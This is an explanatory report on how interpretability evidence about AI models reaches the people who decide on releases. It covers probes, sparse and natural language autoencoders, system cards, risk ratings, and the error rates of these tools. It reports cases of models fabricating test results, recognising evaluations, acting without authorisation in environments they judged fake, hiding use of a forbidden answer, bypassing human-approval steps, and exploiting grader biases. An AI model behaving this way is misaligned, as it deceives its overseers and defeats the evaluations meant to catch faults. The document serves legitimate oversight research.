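# Reporting probabilistic interpretability evidence to people making deployment decisions

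## What interpretability findings are and who has to act on them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. This is necessary because engineers choose how a neural network learns but not what it learns, and nobody can look up what it has learned in the source code.

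Some interpretability research now informs decisions about whether to release a model. Anthropic reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that it used a new interpretability method when it audited two of its Claude models before release. Results of this kind are uncertain, because a detector misses some faults and flags some models that have none, and a written description of a model's internal state can be wrong. The people who decide on a release therefore need to know both what the researchers found and how far to rely on it. Forensic scientists and intelligence analysts have also long had to report uncertain findings to people who must act on them.

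In this report, a finding is what researchers observed when studying a model's internals, before anyone draws conclusions from it. A null finding means that they searched the internals and did not find what they were looking for.

### Ways of looking inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. People can't read activations directly, but they contain the information the model is using, and all the methods below start from them.

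A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations and outputs a score for some property. Researchers build one by collecting activations from examples with and without the property, then fitting the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Barez and colleagues recount that early probes tested whether a layer's activations held information such as sentence length or a word's grammatical category. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, bears more directly on safety. It reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by cheating, and describes probes that detect it.

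Researchers using a probe must decide beforehand what to look for. To find learned features, they instead use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a weighted sum of vectors from a dictionary it learned during training. People label these components later, after inspecting them, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers found a feature in one Claude model that became active on text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge.

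In a steering experiment, researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or remove one, and watch how the model's behaviour changes. When the Anthropic researchers turned up the bridge feature, the model began to mention the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. This showed that the feature influenced the output, which the researchers could not have shown by inspecting the feature and labelling it.

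A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English in place of the dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it from two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The score improves as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to check against, so reconstruction quality has to serve as a proxy for whether the text is true.

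In one example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the NLA's text mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the model had written it. Another result from the same work matters more for a release. On 26% of the problems in a popular coding set, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the exercise as a test. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its written output. It was under 1% in a sample of ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised as one is weaker evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

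### The release decision and its documents

A company that has trained a model can offer it to everyone, restrict it to chosen customers, keep it for internal use, or hold it back for more work. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it decided not to make the model generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity.

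Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists assess the risks and draft a report, which other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the management, receive the report after that decision. Their explicit approval is required if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers already impose.

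OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the outcome. The group works from reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that it advises on whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy. These rules may change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, a month after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company.

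Neither procedure turns measurements into a verdict automatically. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like."

Three kinds of document carry the evidence to the people who decide, or explain the decision to everyone else.

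A system card describes how a developer tested a particular model and what the tests showed. The card for Mythos Preview covers cybersecurity skills, alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended), the model's welfare and users' impressions, among other things. Cards also contain overall judgements, such as Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 5's alignment risk as "very low". Cards are long, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the card for those two models has more than 200 pages.

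Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Its policy requires each report to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and reach an overall assessment. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk, which a system card need not do. If the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must analyse that model separately.

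AI companies have borrowed the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer writes it, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator receives it. Unlike a collection of good test results, a safety case must explain why the results are sufficient, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. By that standard, an Anthropic risk report is closer to a safety case than a system card is. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding a separate "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, so that reviewers do not depend on the developer to point out gaps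 in its own reasoning.

### What outside reviewers see

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer of a risk report receives nearly the whole text. The company may remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. It must arrange a review only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when a report covers models able to automate AI research and the public version omits too much for an outsider to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers work from the report and from answers to follow-up questions, and the terms do not mention access to the model.

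Other outsiders test the models themselves, but usually late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, external evaluators often tested the final version shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model only internally, and that many depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around the model as on the model itself.

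OpenAI has begun to give evaluators earlier access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will work inside OpenAI: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

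The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. Without that right, a reader could not tell whether the evaluators had looked somewhere and found nothing or had never been allowed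 to look.

### Four statements about one result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model tends to slip deliberate errors into the code it writes. Researchers have a probe for this fault. They have tried it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and on comparable models without it. It fired on 80% of the faulty models and on 5% of the sound ones. On the new model it stays silent. (The figures are invented.)

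People can say four different things about this silence, and each calls for a different kind of knowledge.

| Statement | Example | Who is competent to make it |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers observed | "The probe's score stayed below the alarm threshold throughout the test." | The researchers who ran the probe |
| How strongly the observation favours one proposition over another | "This silence is nearly five times as probable if the model is sound as if it has the fault." | Specialists who know how the probe performed on models with and without the fault |
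| How probable the proposition is, given everything known | "There is about a 2% chance that the model has the fault." | Assessors who hold all the evidence, including behavioural tests and the record of earlier models |
| What to do | "Release the model, and monitor the code it writes." | The executives with authority over the release, who answer for the consequences |

The probe stayed silent for 95% of the sound test models and 20% of the faulty ones, so "nearly five times" is the ratio of those two rates. The 2% figure depends on both the probe's result and how likely the fault seemed beforehand. That calculation is easiest to follow in odds.

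Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. If 10 models in every 100 have the fault, the probability of the fault is 10% and the odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The probability equals the first number divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 1 to 9 give 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, or 10%. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%.

Evidence multiplies the odds. If assessors begin at 9 to 1 that the new model is sound, and the probe's silence is 4.75 times as probable from a sound model as from one with the fault, that silence moves them to about 43 to 1, which leaves a roughly 2% chance that the fault is there. If they begin at even odds, the same silence moves them only to 4.75 to 1, and the chance of the fault is still about 17%. Even if the probe specialists did flawless work, they would have no particular standing to say which starting point was right.

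An executive who is told that a model has a 2% chance of having a fault also needs to know what the fault could do and who would catch it before deciding whether to release the model, because the chance of serious harm depends on both. The executive might accept 2% for a model whose code a programmer reviews line by line, but refuse it for a model that will work unsupervised on the company's own training systems.

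In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on this last gap. They argue that evidence about how a system works is not enough to authorize its deployment. Authorization should also depend on the particular use, independent checks, monitoring, and someone's power to withdraw permission. They cite a study in one clinical setting that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazard information could be detected in a model's activations and how well the model's outputs dealt with it. One clinical study cannot show how wide the gap is elsewhere, and their argument is aimed at fields such as medicine and credit, where someone can often check an output independently. A tendency that a model shows only when it is not being tested is harder to check from outside, so a finding about the model's internals may matter more there, though it would still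 not settle whether 2% is acceptable.

The executive who has to judge this can seldom check the underlying finding. Repeating the measurement would take the model's activations, the probe, the test models and some weeks of a specialist's time. A chief executive could order that work but would still need someone to interpret the output. Anthropic says the results of its older tools are complex objects that trained researchers must interpret with care. An NLA produces plain English, which is easier to read but not much easier to verify. Anyone with the transcript can catch a description that invents a detail of the text, but even the researchers find it hard to confirm a claim about the model's internal reasoning. Board members work from a document, and the public gets a redacted version of it. If the document says the probe flagged nothing, most of these readers can judge that result only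 from the surrounding text, which may not mention that the same probe missed one faulty model in five.

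## How developers report interpretability findings in release documents

Anthropic's system cards include white-box analyses, the company's term for sections on what its researchers found inside a model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is useful to read closely because it sets out a procedure, two worked examples and a conclusion within a few pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and the white-box analysis covers Mythos 5.1.

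The analysis appears in a section of the card on how far readers can rely on the alignment assessment. Much of that assessment consists of observing the model in simulated situations, and Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions in them. Researchers who study the model's internals do not have to take its written reasoning at face value.

### From flagged transcripts to a conclusion

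The researchers started from session transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Most of these transcripts, and all the activations in the published analysis, came from an early snapshot of the model saved during training.

A Claude model, acting as investigator, then read each transcript with the help of an NLA and looked for places where the internal state of the model being studied differed from what that model had written, or went beyond what its behaviour showed. Claude sorted the investigator's findings into patterns, which people reviewed. Each pattern was also rated on a five-point scale for how informative the decoded internal state was about the model's motives, regardless of what the model had done.

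Anthropic lists ten patterns. Several concern honesty. The model leaves out a caveat that its internal state marks as important, or it does something it internally represents as against the rules and describes it as routine. Several others concern tests. In some transcripts the model recognises a test, never mentions it and behaves well. In others it takes the environment to be fake and carries out an unauthorised action. In another pattern, the model reasons at length about whether to do something harmful, although the readout suggests that it has already decided to do it.

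Anthropic writes in a one-sentence conclusion that these issues are consistent with what it has seen in earlier models and that it does not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

One worked example illustrates a pattern called "fabrication awareness". In a chat session with no tools for running code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. In its testing notes, it claimed that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had run nothing. The NLA's text for those words described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment" and the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

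Anyone with the transcript can confirm that the claim was false, because the model had no means of running the game. According to the NLA's text, the model also represented the claim as invented while writing it, which would make the claim a fabrication rather than a mistake. This second point is the valuable part of the finding, but nobody can check it against the transcript.

In the other example, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and pointing them towards a therapist and the people around them. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but at several points the NLA's text described the exchange as synthetic and as something to be scored. This reading has some support from outside the NLA, because the conversation was a simulated test and, much later,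 the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay.

### What a decision-maker cannot work out

An executive who reads these pages learns how Anthropic examined the model's internals and what kinds of things it found. The pages include concrete examples that a summary limited to "no significant concerns" would have left out. The executive will find it much harder to judge how far the findings support the conclusion.

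Anthropic does not give the number of transcripts or how many fell into each pattern, so readers can't tell whether fabrication awareness describes two sessions or two hundred. The five-point ratings are the closest thing in the procedure to a measure of how strong the evidence is, but Anthropic does not publish them or state who assigned them.

Even with the counts, a reader would need a comparison group, because the researchers studied transcripts that already looked bad and the investigator's task was to find mismatches in them. If it found mismatches just as often in unremarkable transcripts, the ones it found here would be weak evidence of why the model misbehaved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test awareness between coding problems and ordinary use, but the white-box section of the card has no similar comparison for its ten patterns. The section's comparison with earlier models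 has no figures.

Error rates are also missing, and they can greatly change what a result means. When the coding probe flagged nothing, the chance of a fault fell from 10% to about 2%. If the probe had caught only 30% of faulty models instead of 80%, with the same false-alarm rate, the chance would have fallen only to about 8%. A developer could truthfully write "the probe flagged nothing" in either case.

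The matching figure for an investigator with an NLA would be how often it uncovers a hidden motive in a model organism that has one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents with an NLA did better than those using other methods. With a detection rate from such a test, readers of the card could have judged how far its conclusion should reassure them. Outside reviewers have raised the same issue about Anthropic's wider alignment testing. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, said its main disagreement with the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about the assessment's sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect problems that are present.

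The analysis also used an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. Anthropic may have trained some of these behaviours out before release, or later training may have made them harder to see. The analysis includes no activations from the final version, so readers cannot tell whether either happened.

The wording is also firmer in the list of patterns than in the worked examples. In the examples, Anthropic writes that the NLA's explanations "suggested" or "indicated" something. In the list, it writes that the model "thinks the environment is fake" and "internally knows it was fabricated", and only one of the ten entries mentions the interpretability readout as the source. Someone who reads only the list will mistake these inferences for observations.

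The executive summary covers the behavioural audit, the monitoring of internal use and an incident during external testing, but doesn't mention the NLA analysis. The section on alignment risk covers the whole alignment chapter in one sentence, which states that none of the chapter's observations implies more risk than Claude Mythos 5 posed. A board member could approve of that sentence without knowing that white-box evidence was a small part of its basis.

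### Better reporting in the same documents

Other sections of the card include much of what the white-box section lacks. For the automated behavioural audit, Anthropic gives the number of investigations, about 4,100 per model, and plots 95% confidence intervals. It also checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. For that check it reports the sample (500 transcripts from biology and chemistry tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests), the scoring scale and the highest score. The check found no evidence of deliberate underperformance, and readers can see how large the search was, but not how often the method would miss a case.

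In a few places, the card also says explicitly how strong the evidence is. Mythos 5.1 sometimes bypassed steps that needed human approval, but it probed the limits of its permissions slightly less than Claude Opus 5 did. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence" that the model is overeager to finish tasks, rather than seeking more control over its environment. Anthropic thus names two explanations and says which one the observation favours and how strongly. This finding concerns behaviour, but the same form would suit an NLA finding. For fabrication awareness, the two explanations might be that the model knew it was inventing a result, or that the NLA had only picked up from the conversation that no test had been run.

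Anthropic came closer to this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of that model's card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion page, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, recounts how an early version saw a forbidden answer by accident, then used it and disguised the fact. Both features were active, and the NLA's text described a response designed to cheat while keeping "plausible deniability".

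The two methods agreed here, although both read the same model's activations and could share some errors. Anthropic also reported the explanations it had weighed, and was "fairly confident" that such behaviour reflected attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means rather than the pursuit of hidden goals. It added that it had not observed the behaviour in the final version. "Fairly confident" has no defined meaning, but decision-makers can still see that some doubt remains about why the model behaved this way.

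Release documents also include statements from external evaluators, which are often more hedged than the developer's own text. In the Mythos 5.1 card, METR writes that the model is "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It lists its evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and discloses that it used one more source it cannot name. METR (2026) explains that it drafted the summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR then approved the final version.

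### Putting a number on test awareness

In November 2026 Anthropic turned part of its white-box analysis into a score for the card on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for particular internal states. One of these was evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses the method and its weaknesses.

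A score of 1 means that the state is absent from the readouts. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but has no connection to anything the model does. At 6 or above, the readouts link the state to a concrete choice or action. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score 6 or more:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
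|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

This is a clear improvement on the list of ten patterns because it gives readers a frequency, a rule for what counts and a comparison with earlier models. They still need to know how often the judge would give a 6 to a transcript that doesn't deserve it. If the pipeline makes such errors at the same rate for every model, the rise from 35% to 43% may be real even though each figure is somewhat wrong. But if newer models' activations are easier to read, or easier to read too much into, part of the rise could come from the tools.

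If the judge is accurate, Mythos 5.2 had some awareness of being tested in at least 43% of transcripts, and possibly many more. Readers could easily mistake the 43% for the total, but transcripts in which the model recognised the test without acting on that knowledge can fall below the cut-off. The cheema post argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear.

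The post's second criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This matters more for a release than the first criticism, because the audit makes the model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and less safe than it is if the model treats a suspected test as a game in which nothing counts.

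Research from other developers suggests that models may behave better or worse when they recognise a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. It also cites researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who found in 2026 that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. Gemini took more unethical actions when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a capability challenge. In two of the ten patterns in the Mythos 5.1 card, the model also believed the environment was fake but still failed the test. Readers therefore cannot assume that 43% awareness means the audit is too favourable.

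Researchers can use steering to measure which way a model's recognition of a test shifts its behaviour. They suppress the internal representation of being tested, run the same tests again and compare the results. They also need a control run in which they disturb the activations by a similar amount in an unrelated direction, because any disturbance may change what a model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on inhibiting these representations. With a result of this kind printed beside the 43%, a decision-maker would know whether to discount the audit or treat it as a worst case.

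### "Very low" and "low"

White-box findings reach most decision-makers only after Anthropic has combined them with all its other evidence into an overall risk rating. Anthropic has used two phrases for nearly all of its misalignment ratings. The earlier one goes back at least to October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act autonomously in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

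| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report by Bowman and colleagues | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" |
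| August 2026 | Anthropic's Risk Report | "low" |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | "low" |

In April, Anthropic believed that the risk had risen but kept the phrase, adding a qualification. In August, it changed the phrase to "low", although it believed that its arguments likely still supported a lower rating. Anthropic explains in the Mythos 5.1 card that the change reflects greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

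One sensible defense of this is that "low" is the better estimate of the overall risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 0.1% if the company's argument is sound and 5% if it has a serious flaw. If the authors are certain that the argument is sound, the overall risk is 0.1%. If they come to think that there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, it rises almost sixfold, to about 0.6% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%), even though they could still think the argument is probably sound.

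Anthropic may instead have meant that its best estimate of the risk had not changed and that it chose the higher word as a precaution. The card's explanation fits either reading. An executive would want to know which is right, because a risk that has actually risen calls for stronger safeguards, whereas new evidence about the incidents might restore confidence in the argument. Intelligence analysts avoid this ambiguity by stating probability and confidence separately.

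In the August report, reduced confidence led to a higher rating for one kind of risk but not for another. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report, observes that the rating for automated research and development stayed at "low" but "with noticeably less conviction". The commentary links this to the company's best task-based tests, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from another.

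News coverage made the distinction even less clear. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of the cybersecurity incidents. The article's opening did not convey that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating, though the headline was defensible because the report described other worrying developments.

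Neither phrase comes with a numerical range or a time period in the card's executive summary or in the section where Anthropic updates the rating, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" refers to a year, a model's time in service or something else. One reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 100,000 chance. For catastrophic harm, those two readers should probably make different decisions. The card also rates the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible", and nothing indicates whether that is higher or lower than the plain "low" for misalignment.

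Anthropic described alignment risk as "low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 card but "very low" in the detailed section, and corrected the summary on June 25. The error was in the part of the document that busy people are most likely to read. It would have been easier to notice if each phrase had stood for a range that was printed beside it.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who regularly writes long reviews of system cards, more bluntly describes the risk categories as "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes an intuitive judgement. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains "low" for the 5.2 models. He complains that, for the biology results, Anthropic does not explain what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Readers can therefore see each score rise from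 one model to the next but cannot tell how close the company is to a different conclusion.

Mowshowitz disagrees outright on automated research. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. One test Anthropic had applied to Mythos 5.1 was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. The estimate is just short of a doubling, but its range extends well past it. Mowshowitz may or may not be right that the 5.2 models should have triggered the threshold, but reporting only "not crossed" would hide how close the call was.

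Outsiders also have to judge what a developer has left out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the August document for revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. He finds the document moderately reassuring, assuming that Anthropic is not silently omitting the worst. Readers have to make the same assumption about the white-box section of the Mythos 5.1 card, which Anthropic introduces as a selection of "interesting behaviors". Anthropic has since announced that it will regularly publish, outside system cards, what it learns about model behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Published criteria would let readers tell whether researchers never saw an unreported pattern or saw it and did not find it interesting.

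### What the law asks for

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. It does not specify how to express uncertainty about those results.

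The European code is more demanding on this point. Companies that sign it agree to set their limits for acceptable risk with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their evaluations and safeguards. But they can express the risk itself in numbers or in words, so a signatory can comply while describing a risk as "low" without giving a range.

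## How interpretability findings can mislead

A developer would need to know how its white-box findings can go wrong before it could publish error rates for them. Researchers have measured several types of error, mostly on small open models, where they can retrain the interpretability tools and check the results.

### What an NLA's score measures

Anthropic's researchers train an NLA in two stages. In the first, a Claude model reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, and the researchers train both halves of the NLA on these guesses. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the describing half whenever the rebuilding half gets closer to the original activation.

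Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

An NLA that always rebuilt the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

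Neither the reward nor the score depends on whether the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found that its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show mainly that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good", according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

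Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs often produce made-up details. For example, the NLA's output for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about finer details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions in the text were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes.

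These percentages cover only claims about the text the model was reading. Nobody knows whether claims about its reasoning, such as "the model knows this result is invented", are right more often or less often than those.

### NLAs that started from false descriptions

In 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's initial guesses. They trained two NLAs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, changing only those guesses. They had Claude guess normally for one NLA and told it to make every statement false for the other. In its false guess about an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

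| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A statement counts as "plausible" here if another Claude model judges it true of the text. The second NLA eventually rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's statements less plausible.

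One likely reason is that a few true words carry most of the information. Claude usually quoted the end of the snippet correctly even when it made up everything else, and an NLA whose initial guesses covered only the end of the snippet still reached an FVE of 0.67. False details can also carry information if the errors follow a pattern. In a separate experiment on another Qwen model, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in an NLA's descriptions had no basis in the text. Yet swapping them for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, three times as much as rewriting the topic and style did, apparently because the rebuilding half had learned to decode the wrong names.

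The researchers who ran the false-guess experiment caution that they used one small, dated model and little training data, and they say only that their results cast doubt on NLAs if those results hold at a larger scale. The 99.3% figure doesn't describe Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, which makes far more accurate statements. But that NLA has an FVE of only 0.61, lower than either of the small ones, which is further evidence that a higher FVE doesn't always mean more accurate statements.

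When Claude ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 training steps. Training seems to remove statements that don't help reconstruction, but false statements that do help can survive. A developer who cites a high reconstruction score to support a particular NLA sentence therefore gives readers little reason to believe that sentence.

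### Attempts at a repair

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) with an added reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. When they applied these throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Where the ordinary NLA had named the wrong university, the new one gave "likely university setting". Applying the reward and penalty only in a short final phase improved accuracy substantially and added little vagueness.

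The judge in this scheme compares claims with the text and its likely continuations. It ignores claims about the model's inner state, so they neither raise nor lower the reward. An NLA might become more truthful about the model's reasoning as a side effect, but the reward does not measure that.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead proposes changing the model under study so that others can decode its activations and check each claim separately. This could make explanations easier to verify, but a developer who trains a model to have readable activations may end up with activations that read well and leave out important information.

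Bazzani and Mossing also built tests that resemble an auditor's work, using the small model Qwen3-8B. In one, they gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. They repeated the last question without the mark to learn whether the mark had caused the model's error. They then tested whether the NLA's text could be used to distinguish errors caused by the mark from errors the model would have made anyway. Scores on this test stopped improving after 100 training steps, and none of the new designs helped much.

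Some researchers suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. In an earlier study they cite, NLAs and several other methods predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than a reader of the transcript. This is a serious limitation for release decisions, which often depend on questions such as whether the model would still have behaved well if it had not suspected a test.

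Their test of fabrication was more encouraging. They gave the model clerical tasks it could not complete and kept the cases in which it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. On transcripts with no fabrication, the NLA's text wrongly suggested one only about 1% of the time. The Mythos 5.1 card has no false-positive rate for "fabrication awareness", but the 1% figure comes from a much smaller model, and the test's results varied so widely between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare NLAs. The NLA may also have picked up only signs in the conversation that the task was impossible, as may be the case with the "fabrication awareness" pattern.

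### How often an audit finds a known fault

For the auditing test mentioned earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that graders score such recipes higher. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known grader errors.

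Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the model's hidden motive about 12–15% of the time, four to five times as often as agents with other tools. This is progress, because earlier tools had not reliably succeeded without the data. But at least 85% of these investigations missed a motive that was known to exist, so a single investigation that finds nothing is only slight evidence that a model is sound.

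Running more investigations with the same NLA may not help a developer much, because they can all miss the same things. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 of them would all fail only about 6% of the time, but investigations that share an NLA are not independent. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located the relevant feature. The team also trained NLAs on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the depth it used in its main evaluations of Claude models. Explanations from those NLAs mentioned individual biases but never the idea of reward-model bias that connected them, so more runs at that depth might never have found the answer.

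In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand which layer to use. Bazzani and Mossing had the same problem with models trained to conceal a secret word, because an NLA worked better on some of them with an early layer. They now give the NLA 28 layers at once, which improved its results on those models.

### Probes that have learned something else

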